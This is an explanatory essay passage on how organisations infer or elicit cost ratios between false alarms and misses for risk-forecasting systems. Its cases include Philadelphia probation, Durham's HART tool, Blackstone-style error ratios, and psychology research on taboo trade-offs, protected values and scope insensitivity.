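Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, worked out when a record of decisions is enough to recover a weight. In inverse decision theory, an analyst knows the probability of the event in each past case and sees what the decision-maker did. A decision-maker who minimises expected harm acts when the probability is above some threshold *c*, which equals the harm of a false alarm when the harms of a false alarm and a missed event are scaled to add up to 1. The analyst estimates *c* by finding the probability at which the decisions switch.

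A manager's weight can be inferred only from her decisions on uncertain cases. Every manager pays a claim that is certainly honest and suspends one that is certainly fraudulent, so her weight can't be inferred from even a thousand such decisions. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no amount of data is enough without uncertainty. When cases are uncertain, the number of decisions needed depends on how many fall close to the threshold.

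Suppose a manager switches at about 72%. In the table above, 57 claims a year score between 68.75% and 71.9%, and 48 score between 71.9% and 75%. By Laidlaw and Russell's formula, the analyst needs about 9,200 decisions to be 95% sure of locating her threshold to within about three points. That is slightly less than a month of claims, though only three or four on each side of the threshold are close enough to help locate it. The formula assumes that she never misapplies her threshold.

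The results cover some decision-makers who use the evidence badly, such as an emergency doctor who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the analyst knows which evidence the doctor uses, the formula barely changes. If not, the analyst needs to observe many more decisions, but can still recover the weight under certain conditions. In both cases, the doctor must choose the best cut-off for the evidence she uses, so the results don't cover someone who misjudges how likely the event is and sets her cut-off accordingly.

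### Strict, or mistaken about the risk?

Suppose two managers at the agency decide claims by hand. Anna judges the probability of fraud correctly and considers an undetected fraud as bad as a wrongful suspension, so she suspends a claim when the probability is above 50%. Beth considers a wrongful suspension 2.5 times as bad as an undetected fraud, so she suspends when she believes the probability is above 71.4%. But she thinks the odds of fraud are 2.5 times as high as they are.

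| True probability of fraud | Anna believes | Anna's decision | Beth believes | Beth's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | Pay | 52% | Pay |
| 40% | 40% | Pay | 62.5% | Pay |
| 49% | 49% | Pay | 70.6% | Pay |
| 51% | 51% | Suspend | 72.2% | Suspend |
| 70% | 70% | Suspend | 85% | Suspend |

Anna and Beth make the same decision on every claim, so an analyst can't tell them apart from any number of records. An analyst who assumes that both know the true probabilities will assign both a cost ratio *k* of 1, which is right for Anna but wrong for Beth, whose *k* is 0.4. In general, if someone multiplies the true odds by *m*, an analyst can infer only the product of *k* and *m* from her decisions. That product is 1 for both Anna (1 × 1) and Beth (0.4 × 2.5).

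The difference matters once the agency buys a calibrated model. If the agency uses the weight inferred from Beth's record, the software will suspend above 50% and make 1,200 wrongful suspensions a year. If it uses the weight she actually holds, the threshold will be 71.4% and the software will make 240 wrongful suspensions a year. Showing both managers the true fraud rates would make Beth more lenient but wouldn't change Anna's decisions.

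Laidlaw and Russell assume that the decision-maker and the analyst both know the true probabilities, which they say is rarely true in practice. They also propose using their method to test for discrimination by estimating a separate threshold for each group, and the assumption affects this use too. If a doctor treats insured patients at a lower probability of a heart attack than uninsured ones, she may care less about the uninsured, or she may wrongly believe that their risk is lower. Either would be a reason to step in, but the remedies differ.

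Overestimation might also explain why the Cleveland Clinic doctors in the previous section called a 5% risk of a blood clot "high" but gave injections to half of the patients whose predicted risk was 1.25%. A doctor who thought the risk was about four times the prediction could treat such a patient and still keep to a 5% threshold.

A record of decisions doesn't contain enough information to separate beliefs from weights. The agency could ask its managers to write down a probability before each decision, then compare those estimates with the outcomes. It could also show them a calibrated probability and see whether their decisions change, although a manager who distrusts the model may keep using her own estimate. Comparisons between error counts largely avoid the problem, provided the operator believes the counts, because she doesn't have to estimate how many people each system would harm.

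## What happened when agencies set weights for working systems?

Philadelphia's Adult Probation and Parole Department has used forecasts since 2009 to decide how closely to supervise offenders. *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending* (Barnes and Hyatt, 2012) describes how the department's leaders had to choose a harm weight for the system and what happened to their first answer.

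### Ten to one in Philadelphia

Before the forecasts, most offenders saw a probation officer once a month for 10 to 15 minutes, whatever their record. The department wanted to spend more time on people who might become violent and less on everyone else. It worked with the University of Pennsylvania, where the statistician Richard Berk advised on the models. The models used a random forest, a collection of hundreds of decision trees that each vote on a case.

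The system puts every new case into one of three groups. High Risk means it predicts a charge for a serious crime (murder, attempted murder, aggravated assault, robbery or a sexual crime) within two years. Moderate Risk means it predicts only lesser offences, and Low Risk means it predicts no offences. For the High Risk group, a false alarm is someone in the group who faces no serious charge in those two years, and a miss is someone outside it who does face one.

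The researchers needed a cost ratio to build a model, so they asked the leaders how much worse it was to put a future serious offender in a lower group than to supervise someone else as High Risk. The leaders said ten times. But a model built with that ratio put far more people in the High Risk group than the department could supervise. After weeks of studying caseloads and staffing, the leaders had concluded that they could handle at most about 15% of cases at that level.

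This result isn't surprising. A cost ratio of 10 gives a decision threshold of 1/11, or 9.1%. In the data for the latest model, 9.7% of all cases led to a serious charge, so even someone of average risk would have been above the threshold.

The researchers then rebuilt the model until the High Risk group was a manageable size. The latest version, Model C, gave these results on the cases used to build it.

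| | Serious charge within two years | No serious charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast High Risk | 7,112 | 11,700 | 18,812 (15.7%) |
| Forecast Moderate or Low Risk | 4,468 | 96,655 | 101,123 (84.3%) |

There were 11,700 false alarms and 4,468 misses, or 2.6 false alarms per miss. Barnes and Hyatt call this the final "cost ratio" and write that the department considered a miss slightly more than 2½ times as bad as a false alarm.

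### Did the leaders change their minds?

The leaders gave up the ratio of 10 because the caseload was too large, and they still considered misses "vastly more of a concern" than false alarms. Reading 2.6 as a harm weight would imply that they had decided missing a violent offender was only about a quarter as bad as they had first thought, and nothing in Barnes and Hyatt's account suggests that they did.

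Later events also suggest that capacity drove the number. The researchers tested the department's three successive models on cases from 2001, which they hadn't used to build any of them. With each new model, the share of cases in the High Risk group rose, from 12.0% to 13.5% and then 14.9%, and false alarms per miss rose from 1.49 to 1.75 and then 2.03. According to Barnes and Hyatt, the increase was largely intentional, because managers had found they could cope with more High Risk forecasts. Many of the new forecasts were for people already under High Risk supervision, and slightly under half of the High Risk caseload was in jail or prison on any given day.

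The limit affected what counted as a miss. Adding burglary and simple assault to the list of serious crimes, or looking five years ahead instead of two, would have counted more people as actual serious offenders. To stay within the 15% limit, the department might then have needed a model that made more misses than false alarms, which its leaders would not accept. They kept the shorter list and the two-year period.

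Arguably, the leaders learned something about the harms too. Barnes and Hyatt describe a false alarm mainly as an unnecessary use of staff time. If that time is scarcer than the leaders had realised, each false alarm does more harm, because it takes an officer away from somebody else. An interviewer could reasonably show them the caseload and ask whether they still thought 10 was right. But their answer would depend on the number of officers, and a new budget could change it without making any crime more or less serious. Their answer would also leave out what close supervision is like for a person who doesn't need it.

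The department could have recorded the weight of 10 and treated the 15% as a separate limit. It could then have filled its places in order of risk, much as the benefits agency rations its reviews. Weights of 5 and 10 give the same list as long as both would justify filling every place. The weight would still help the department decide whether to pay for more places. Suppose the first person below the limit has a 15% risk. In units of one false alarm, the expected harm is 10 × 0.15 = 1.5 if he is left out and 0.85 if he is included, so another place would be worth 0.65 units. With a weight of 2.6, the expected harm of leaving him out would be only 0.39, less than the 0.85 from including him, and the department would see no reason to hire anyone.

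### Why 2.6 is not a cost ratio

The 2.6 is an error-count ratio, false alarms divided by misses, like the 8.2 for the ovarian tumour model. It depends on the two error rates and on how common the event is:

error-count ratio = (false-alarm rate × people without the event) / (miss rate × people with the event)

Model C had a false-alarm rate of 10.8% among the 108,355 cases without a serious charge and a miss rate of 38.6% among the 11,580 cases with one. If serious charges had been half as common and both rates had stayed the same, the ratio of false alarms to misses would have been 5.5, even with no change in anyone's view of the harms.

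The cost ratio affects these counts only by setting the threshold, and the same threshold can produce very different counts in different populations. The three invented populations below each have 1,000 people and perfectly calibrated forecasts. In each, the agency uses a cost ratio of 10, so it flags everyone whose risk is above 9.1%.

| Population | Whom the agency flags | False alarms | Misses | Error-count ratio |
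|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people at 50% risk, 900 at 1% | The 100 | 50 | 9 | 5.6 |
| 100 people at 90% risk, 900 at 5% | The 100 | 10 | 45 | 0.2 |
| 500 people at 10% risk, 500 at 1% | The first 500 | 450 | 5 | 90 |

All three agencies make the best decisions for a weight of 10, but none has ten false alarms per miss. In the second population, the agency could reach that ratio only by flagging hundreds of people at 5% risk. Flagging each of them would add an expected harm of 0.95 to prevent an expected harm of 0.5.

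The ratio of 10 to 1 applies only at the threshold, where flagging eleven people who each have a risk of 1/11 produces ten false alarms and prevents one miss. The error-count ratio is the total number of false alarms divided by the total number of remaining misses, including errors in cases that were easy to decide and errors that no sensible threshold would have prevented.

Lawyers have made the same mistake about criminal trials. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Many people have taken this to mean that jurors should convict only if they are at least 91% certain of guilt, and that trials will then free ten guilty defendants for each innocent one they convict. In *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, DeKay (1996) showed that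 the second inference is wrong, because a 91% standard can lead to any ratio of errors, depending on how well juries tell guilty defendants from innocent ones and how many defendants are guilty. Wrongful convictions could even outnumber wrongful acquittals. DeKay blames the desire for a particular ratio of errors and doesn't object to probability thresholds.

A target ratio can also reward pointless harm. If a court system convicts 5 innocent people and acquits 20 guilty ones, it can reach a ratio of ten to one by acquitting another 30 guilty people, which doesn't help anyone who is innocent.

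In *The Criminal Justice System as a Problem in Binary Classification*, Cullerne Bown (2018) says that no one has refuted DeKay's argument and concludes that the law has no sound way to derive policies from such ratios. He gives an example of two policies for the same set of cases.

| | Guilty, convicted | Guilty, acquitted | Innocent, acquitted | Innocent, convicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 560 | 1,300 | 7,913 | 385 |
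| Policy Y | 288 | 1,572 | 8,197 | 101 |

Cullerne Bown says that we need a rule to know which policy is better, and he proposes a measure from research on search engines. But a harm weight is enough to choose between these two policies. Policy Y convicts 284 fewer innocent people and acquits 272 more guilty ones, so it is better if convicting an innocent person is at least 0.96 times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. Anyone who agrees with Blackstone should choose Y. A target of ten wrongful acquittals per wrongful conviction doesn't clearly favor either policy, because the ratio is 3.4 under X and 15.6 under Y.

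The Philadelphia counts aren't enough to work out the leaders' weight either, though they set loose limits on it. Compared with putting nobody in the High Risk group, Model C catches 7,112 serious offenders and adds 11,700 false alarms, which is worthwhile if *k* is above 1.6. Compared with putting everybody in that group, it avoids 96,655 false alarms and misses 4,468 offenders, which is worthwhile if *k* is below 21.6. Both 2.6 and the original 10 lie between these limits. To find the weight the system implies, one would have to look at people who only just made it into the High Risk group. If 20% of them went on to face a serious charge, the implied *k* would be 4.

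### The murder forecast that lost to flagging nobody

Berk and several colleagues had built an earlier model for the same department to forecast who would be charged with murder or attempted murder within two years. Officials had said a miss was about ten times as bad as a false alarm, so the researchers adjusted the model to produce roughly ten false alarms per miss. On the 30,000 cases used to build it, the model made 1,764 false alarms and 185 misses, a ratio of 9.5, which they considered close to the target.

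Seed (2009) objected in a letter about the model, *The use of cost information when defining critical values for prediction*, that this was the wrong way to use the officials' answer. He added up the harm, counting one for each false alarm and ten for each miss. In about 33,000 new cases, 348 people later faced a charge. The model missed 198 of them and raised 2,193 false alarms.

| Policy | False alarms | Misses | Harm at 10 to 1 | Harm at 14.6 to 1 | Harm at 100 to 1 |
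|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the model | 2,193 | 198 | 4,173 | 5,088 | 21,993 |
| Flag nobody | 0 | 348 | 3,480 | 5,088 | 34,800 |

Under the department's own weight, the model did more harm than flagging nobody would have. It identified 150 of the 348 people but raised 2,193 false alarms, so it does less harm than flagging nobody only if a miss is worse than 2,193/150, or 14.6, false alarms, which Seed rounds to 15. He also writes that the model would reduce total harm by 38% if a miss were as bad as 100 false alarms, but his counts give 36.8%.

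Another of his figures needs a larger correction. He says 12% of the people flagged in the cases used to build the model later faced a charge, and gives the calculation as 137/1,764. But 1,764 counts only the false alarms. The model flagged 137 + 1,764 = 1,901 people, so the share is 7.2%. The correction strengthens his argument, because a share of 12% would be above the 9.1% threshold that the department's weight implies and would make flagging the group worthwhile. At 7.2%, the average flagged person was below that threshold.

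Despite Seed's totals, the model did pick out people at higher risk, since 9.1% of the cases it flagged led to a charge, compared with 1.1% of all cases. The fault was that the researchers set the threshold for flagging too low. Some of the people flagged probably had a risk well above 9.1%, and flagging only them could have done less harm than flagging nobody.

Seed made a similar point about logistic regression, the older method that Berk and colleagues had used for comparison. It had flagged only two people because it counted only those whose chance of facing a murder charge was above 50%. Seed argued that this cut-off should have been lowered to 9.1% as well. Even with the 50% cut-off, logistic regression had a total harm of 3,211 on the cases used to build the models, compared with 3,614 for the random forest.

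Berk's side has a good reply to Seed, who describes a false alarm as holding somebody in prison without need. The department used the forecasts to choose people for a special unit, where each officer had fewer than 20 cases and could offer services such as therapy and help with job skills. Its officials weren't very worried about false alarms, since the extra help might be a good idea anyway and many of the people flagged were likely to commit other serious crimes. If a false alarm only means being placed in this unit, a murder is surely more than 14.6 times as bad, and the model is better than flagging nobody.

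But this reply makes the officials' ratio of 10 to 1 hard to believe. It would mean they considered one murder or attempted murder only as bad as giving ten people more supervision than they needed. Perhaps they were describing how many false alarms they would tolerate for each miss. Seed suspected the ratio was too low. The interviewers would have learned more by asking whether, to prevent one murder, the officials would closely supervise 50 people who didn't need it.

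All of these totals also assume that flagging a future offender prevents the crime, which nobody had shown. Suppose close supervision prevents one in ten of the 150 crimes that the model would catch. The department then supervises 2,343 people closely to prevent 15 crimes, which is worthwhile only if a crime is at least 156 times as bad as one person's supervision. A department that believed this ratio was 100 should use the model if supervision always worked, but not if it worked one time in ten.

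### The same model with two different ratios

Durham Constabulary, a police force in the north of England, built a similar system with Geoffrey Barnes, who co-wrote the Philadelphia report. The Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) forecasts whether a suspect in custody will commit a serious offence, only lesser offences or none over the next two years. Durham built it to support the custody officer, who decides whether to release the suspect, prosecute them or divert them from court. The force chose the cost ratios.

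Urwin (2016), in *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*, tested HART on 14,882 custody cases from 2013. Barnes, who supervised Urwin's thesis, had built the model from about 104,000 cases between 2008 and 2012. Both sets of results came from the same model with the same weights.

| | Cases used to build HART | New cases from 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms for high risk, as a share of all cases | 8.6% | 12.2% |
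| Misses for high risk, as a share of all cases | 3.1% | 5.6% |
| False alarms per miss | 2.80 | 2.18 |
| Forecast high risk, no new offence | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Forecast low risk, serious offence | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Ratio of these two extreme errors | 2.19 | 3.07 |

These ratios don't measure how much the force cared about misses. If they did, the first would show its concern falling and the second would show it rising, yet nobody had changed anything. The first ratio fell because both kinds of high-risk error became more common and misses grew faster. The second rose because the system made slightly more extreme false alarms and slightly fewer extreme misses.

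Urwin concludes that HART became more cautious in response to the offending in 2013. HART's trees were fixed, so it couldn't become more cautious, although it may have given more high-risk forecasts because the suspects were different. Recorded violence and sexual offences in Durham were rising at the time, and models usually do worse on new data. Both kinds of high-risk error increased, so HART did worse at separating high-risk suspects from the rest, whatever the cost ratio. It identified 73% of the future serious offenders in the data used to build it and 53% in the new data.

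The thesis gives most weight to the worst error, in which a suspect whom HART forecasts as low risk commits a serious offence. This happened in 108 cases, or 2.4% of the low-risk forecasts. Urwin takes this to mean that the force could be 98% sure of avoiding the worst case if officers followed the tool. But more than 700 other serious offenders had a moderate forecast. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad a moderate forecast for a future serious offender is compared with a low one. Three forecasts and three outcomes produce six kinds of error, which a single ratio can't cover.

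It is also unclear what harm a miss represents. Urwin looked closely at three of the 108 worst errors, two of them picked at random. One suspect was later arrested on suspicion of rape and another over sexual offences involving a child, but the police took no further action in either case. A court found the third not guilty. The system counted all three as serious offenders. Philadelphia also counted charges instead of convictions, because the researchers thought charges were more informative. An official who imagines a rape or a stabbing when she gives her weight is therefore weighing something worse than some of the events the system counts. The counts also leave out serious crimes that never lead to an arrest.

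In autumn 2016, the force asked custody officers to make their own forecasts for 888 cases without seeing HART's. HART rated 15% of the suspects high risk, while the officers rated only 6% that way. When HART gave a high-risk forecast, the officers agreed about one time in ten. The officers' forecasts and HART's labels measured different things. The form asked officers whether they thought the suspect would be arrested for a serious offence, so an officer who put the chance at 35% should have answered no. HART's weights make it label many such people high risk, and on the 2013 data only 34% of its high-risk forecasts came true. An officer could therefore give every suspect the same risk as HART and still disagree with most of its high-risk labels. Durham has since stopped using the tool.

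### What the ratios can and can't be compared on

Taken together, these systems seem to show officials with very different values.

| Forecast | False alarms per miss, cases used to build the model | False alarms per miss, new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Murder or attempted murder, Philadelphia | 9.5 | 11.1 |
| High risk, Philadelphia (Model C) | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| High risk, Durham | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Low risk, Philadelphia (Model C) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
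| Low risk, Durham | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Murder charges followed about 1% of cases and serious charges about 10%, and the first model didn't have to fit a 15% limit. The first row therefore doesn't show that Philadelphia's officials worried four times as much about murder as about serious crime in general.

The low-risk figures are below one because the predicted event in those rows is that someone will commit no offence, so a "false alarm" is a person whom the system wrongly classifies as harmless. Barnes and Hyatt report that Philadelphia's leaders gave this error more weight than placing a harmless person in a higher group. The leaders were cautious in both cases, but the ratio is above one for high risk and below one for low risk. Comparing two agencies' ratios therefore requires knowing which event each system predicts.

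Barnes and Hyatt advise agencies to let their leaders choose the weights, since the leaders will have to deal with the errors. They also advise starting with a rough estimate, building a model, showing the leaders its errors and adjusting the estimate. By their count, Philadelphia discarded at least 30 models. Showing leaders the errors is a sensible way to improve a first estimate, but each time a weight changes, somebody should record whether the leaders now see the harms differently, have run out of staff or want a different balance of errors.

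### Limits on acting in vain

Some Red Cross early-action schemes release money based on a forecast, so that people can prepare before a flood or storm arrives. Sometimes the disaster doesn't come, and the schemes set a limit in advance on how often they may release money in vain.

This limit applies to the share of releases that turn out to be unnecessary, which differs from both the cost ratio and the number of false alarms per miss. Suppose a scheme allows half of its releases to be unnecessary. In one hypothetical country, forecasters issue four flood warnings at 80%, four at 50% and four at 20%. Releasing money for all twelve means six floods and six unnecessary releases on average, so the scheme can act on a probability as low as 20%. In a second country, forecasters issue four warnings at 60% and four at 40%. Acting on all eight also makes half of the releases unnecessary on average,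 but the lowest probability is now 40%. Both countries follow the same rule, but the first acts as if a miss were four times as bad as a false alarm, and the second as if it were 1.5 times as bad.

Donors can understand the rule and check it against the record, and it protects a limited fund from too many false alarms. But it doesn't count the floods for which no money arrived, so a scheme that never released any money would satisfy it. Before agreeing to a limit, a scheme's managers could work out the lowest probability at which they would act and the cost ratio it implies. They could then ask whether they would let a flood hit an unprepared village to avoid that number of unnecessary releases.

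## How do people respond when asked to price harms?

Philadelphia's probation leaders gave researchers a number when asked, though a staff shortage later changed it from 10 to 2.6. Other people refuse to answer or get angry at the question. Many more readily give a number but would have given a different one if the interviewer had described the harm differently. Most research on these reactions studied students or members of the public, so applying it to operators takes some guesswork.

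### Anger at the question

The head of the fictional benefits agency might object to being asked how many undetected frauds are as bad as one wrongful suspension. An undetected fraud costs the agency €3,000, so she may hear the question as "How much money is a family's rent worth to you?"

Psychologists call a value sacred when a community treats it as infinitely important and refuses to compare it with ordinary goods. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues call a choice between a sacred value and money a "taboo trade-off", and a choice between two sacred values a "tragic trade-off". In their first experiment, 127 students from campus political groups, ranging from libertarians to Marxists, rated ordinary deals, such as buying a house, and taboo ones, such as selling votes, organs or the right to adopt an orphan. On a seven-point scale, outrage averaged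 4.48 for the taboo deals and 2.68 for the ordinary ones. The libertarians were hardly bothered by either, while the Marxists disliked even some of the ordinary deals, so an operator's reaction may depend partly on her politics.

The second experiment is closer to an operator's situation. Each of 228 people read one of eight versions of a story about Robert, a hospital director. In the taboo versions, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant to save five-year-old Johnny or on equipment and doctors' salaries. In the tragic versions, he had one liver and had to choose which of two dying boys would receive it. The versions also differed in whether Robert decided quickly and easily or after long and difficult thought. The table gives readers' average outrage at him on a scale from 1 to 7.

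| Robert's choice | Quick decision | Long deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| A child's life or $1 million for the hospital | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| One child's life or another's | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Readers judged Robert more harshly for deliberating when money was involved, but more favorably when it wasn't. They were least outraged (1.51) when he saved Johnny without hesitating and most outraged (5.71) when he thought for a long time and kept the money. Even when he saved Johnny, long deliberation raised their outrage to about 3.4.

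That is awkward for anyone who wants managers to think hard about weights. If outsiders see the agency's question as a choice between money and people, they will think worse of a manager for spending an hour in a careful interview, even if she ends up putting the claimants first. They will think better of her for it if they see the choice as between two groups of people.

However, Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once somebody presents it as routine or tragic. The agency's interviewer could say that money lost to fraud is money that other tenants don't get, but only if that is true. If the treasury keeps whatever the agency saves, the comparison is between claimants and public money, and the interviewer should say so. A manager who stops objecting may still not have thought about the number.

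Money questions may affect the answers that follow them. Tetlock and colleagues asked the students in the first experiment how willing they were to campaign against a proposal to sell adoption rights. Among mainstream liberals and conservatives, willingness averaged about 5.6 if they had already rated the taboo deals and about 4.4 if they hadn't. The researchers call this "moral cleansing". A manager who has just put a price on a suspension might similarly make up for it by giving claimants extra weight in her next answer. Nobody tested that in these experiments, but asking about money last has no downside.

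### "No benefit could justify it"

Some people say, without getting angry, that a harm is unacceptable at any price. Baron and Spranca called these commitments protected values in *Protected Values* (1997). They proposed that such values express absolute rules about actions, such as "never destroy a rainforest", rather than judgements of how bad the consequences are.

The cost-loss model doesn't work if a protected value is taken literally. If a wrongful suspension is infinitely worse than a fraud, the decision threshold is 100% and the agency never suspends anyone whose guilt is in any doubt. If a colleague holds that no fraud is tolerable, his threshold is 0%. These two positions have no meaningful average. Even if every other committee member gives a weight between 2 and 5, one infinite weight makes the committee's average infinite.

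Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, ran seven small experiments to test whether people mean it when they say that no benefit could justify an action. In the first, an interviewer read 50 students 13 situations, such as cutting down an old-growth forest or buying clothes made by young children. The students called 57% of them unacceptable however great the benefits. When asked to imagine a benefit that would justify the action, they could think of one for about half of these, but they withdrew only 10% of their original judgments that the action was unacceptable.

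A later experiment with 63 people is better evidence because it had a control group. The share of protected values fell from 48% to 34% for items where the researchers asked people to look for a counterexample, and went from 46% to 47% for items where they didn't ask. So the request made a difference, but people didn't apply the lesson to their other values. In another experiment, with 46 people, the overall share barely moved (57% before the challenges and 54% after), because some answers changed in the opposite direction.

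Small probabilities had a larger effect. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people to act as regulators deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The harms ranged from a few stomach aches to the extinction of several species. The table shows how often people approved the wheat when its benefit was certain. The right-hand column covers cases where they also said that the wheat was acceptable only if it did no harm, or that it was unacceptable even then.

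| Probability of the harm | No protected value | Protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

In more than two-fifths of the cases where people claimed to accept no harm at all, they accepted a one-in-ten-million chance of it. They may have treated such a small chance as zero, so Baron and Leshner asked another 52 people about the amount of harm as well, from one occurrence to 125. The amount mattered about as much to people with protected values as it did to everyone else, even though one dead dolphin should be as unacceptable as 125 if a value is absolute.

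Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". That seems right for many of their participants, though in 57% of the person-harm pairs in the right-hand column, the participant still refused at the lowest risk. Baron and Leshner also note that a value can survive a challenge and still be very strong, in the sense that only a huge benefit would outweigh it.

An interviewer can use the same approach at the agency. Suppose the manager says that no amount of fraud prevention justifies suspending an honest claimant. The interviewer asks whether she would suspend a group of 100 claims if 99 were fraudulent. If she would, she thinks a wrongful suspension is at most 99 times as bad as an undetected fraud. If she would also suspend all 100 when only 95 were fraudulent, the limit falls to 19 times. She has then given a finite limit without having to state a weight.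 Baron and Leshner suggest starting with small amounts in this way and extrapolating to larger ones, but they leave open whether people would accept the extrapolation. The interviewer should therefore keep asking until the questions cover the error rates the agency expects.

Conflicts between two protected values were less of an obstacle than one might fear. In a further experiment, 52 people imagined being the American president and having to cut government programmes. When two programmes both served protected values, people thought in 66% of cases that cutting either one wouldn't be immoral. In 23% of cases, though, they said that such choices could always be avoided. A manager may similarly insist that better software would remove the conflict between preventing fraud and avoiding wrongful suspensions. The obvious reply is to show her the error counts at several cut-offs.

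Rules about actions can also distort comparisons between errors. Ritov and Baron asked people whether they would cause the extinction of two species to save twenty. According to Baron and Leshner, people typically accept far fewer than 19 extinctions to prevent 20, and those with protected values accept fewer still. This preference for harm through inaction is called omission bias. An agency suspends a claimant but only fails to notice a fraud, so the manager may give the suspension extra weight. She may think that difference is morally important, as many philosophers would, but she should know that her weight includes it. Baron and Leshner suggest, but had not yet tried, asking people to imagine that the same harm had a natural cause. At the agency, the interviewer could ask how bad it would be if a bank's computer failure stopped the claimant's rent.

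The bias doesn't always go in that direction. In *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, Tanner and Medin found that people with protected values tended to prefer acting in environmental scenarios, apparently because they felt obliged to prevent the damage. A fraud investigator who feels a duty to protect public money might likewise give extra weight to missed fraud.

Ritov and Baron report in *Protected values and omission bias* that some people will sacrifice a value to prevent a loss but not to make an equal gain. "The agency saves €3,000" and "the agency doesn't lose €3,000" describe the same event but could get different answers, so an interviewer should use the same wording for every harm on the list.

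### 2,000 birds or 200,000

People who give a number often take little account of how much harm it covers. The best-known example comes from contingent valuation, in which economists ask people what they would pay for something that has no market price. Desvousges and colleagues asked shoppers in Atlanta malls what they would pay to stop birds from dying in oil ponds in the Rocky Mountain states. They told one group that this would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (Carson 1997) gives the results, along with those of a smaller study in which Schkade and Payne had 87 people think aloud while answering the same questionnaire.

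| Birds saved | Description of the share saved | Mean answer, malls | Mean answer, thinking aloud | Thinking aloud, without the two highest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Much less than 1% | $80 | $84 | $54 |
| 20,000 | Less than 1% | $78 | $62 | $62 |
| 200,000 | About 2% | $88 | $122 | $88 |

In the malls, the median was $25 in all three groups. If the answers measured the value of birds, each bird would be worth 4 cents in the first group and about a twentieth of a cent in the third.

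Carson, who had helped develop contingent valuation, objects to both studies. The shoppers filled in the form by themselves, and many were young. The questionnaire also described the numbers as percentages, and a change from "much less than 1%" to "about 2%" doesn't look like a hundredfold increase. A few people gave enormous answers, which can hide a trend in small groups. After removing the most extreme answers, Carson found that the shoppers did offer more for more birds. In the think-aloud study, dropping two answers put the three averages in the expected order. Carson also points out that Exxon paid for both studies while oil companies were arguing against the use of such surveys.

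These objections show that people are not completely insensitive to quantity, but a harm weight requires their valuations to rise in proportion to quantity. Carson's own analysis of the think-aloud data implies that people offered about twice as much for a hundred times as many birds. Economists can accept this, because the first birds saved may be worth more than later ones, and economic theory doesn't specify how much more people should pay. The cost-loss model, however, multiplies one weight by the number of errors. If the agency's head thinks 100 wrongful suspensions are only twice as bad as one, no single weight per suspension can represent her view.

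Another survey that Exxon sponsored, about keeping wilderness areas free from development, found a similar pattern. People offered an average of $29 for one area and $79 for all 57, which together had about ten times as much land. Carson counts more than 30 tests that asked separate groups about different amounts of a good, and argues that good surveys can avoid the problem. The matter isn't settled. In *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, Lopes and Kipperberg (2020) asked Norwegians about preventing Arctic oil spills of four sizes, and their main analysis gave ambiguous results.

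Carson recommends describing the good clearly and explaining how the measure would work, because people fill in whatever the question leaves out. For the agency, this means giving counts as well as percentages, because 80 and 8 wrongful suspensions among 9,500 honest claimants are both "less than 1%".

It also helps to ask one person about several amounts. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman criticized economists' surveys for doing this, arguing that it had led economists to overlook the insensitivity, because people who see the amounts together adjust their answers. An interviewer can use that effect deliberately by asking the manager about 8, 80 and 800 suspensions side by side. Her answers may then be proportional only because she wants to seem consistent, so the interviewer should also ask her why 80 are ten times as bad as 8.

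Some of people's apparent indifference to the number of harms may come from how the question is asked. People with protected values might be expected to be especially indifferent, since someone who cares about a rule shouldn't care how many are harmed. *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* replicated this indifference with one way of eliciting preferences but not with another.

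### Importance scores and long lists

Insensitivity to quantity is a particular problem when managers divide points among harms. In an experiment published in 1993, von Nitzsch and Weber changed the range of outcomes each score covered, and people barely changed their scores.

The effect on a weight can be large. In the earlier swing-weighting example, if the realistic reduction in suspensions is 8 instead of 80 and the agency's head keeps her scores the same, a suspension counts as much as 25 frauds instead of 2.5. The threshold rises from 71% to 96%.

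Stating the range in the question, as swing weighting does, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The interviewer can reduce it further by immediately converting the points into a ratio and reading it back: "This means you would let 25 frauds through to spare one honest claimant. Is that right?"

People also give an objective more total weight when the researcher splits it into parts, as Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt showed in 1988. Suppose the manager divides 100 points between one wrongful suspension and one undetected fraud, and gives them 70 and 30. A consultant then replaces "wrongful suspension" with "missed rent", "distress" and "time spent on an appeal". The manager gives these 35, 25 and 20 points, which leaves 20 for fraud. A suspension now weighs as much as 4 frauds instead of 2.3, and the threshold has risen from 70% to 80%, although the suspension is the same event.

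The higher figure could be right, since the longer list may have reminded her of the appeal. But part of the increase probably comes from a habit of giving every item some weight. Whoever draws up the list therefore has some control over the result, and a fraud team could just as easily raise the weight on undetected fraud by splitting it into five parts. It is sensible to ask for the ratio between whole harms first and use the parts only to check that she has remembered everything. If the total changes, she can say which consequence she had left out.

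### Does the weight exist before the interview?

In the early 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of gambles. One gamble had a high chance of a small win, such as a 90% chance of €10, and the other had a small chance of a large win, such as a 10% chance of €90. Many people chose the gamble with the likely win but put a higher price on the other one. In this pattern, called a preference reversal, people's preference depended on whether they were choosing or setting a price.

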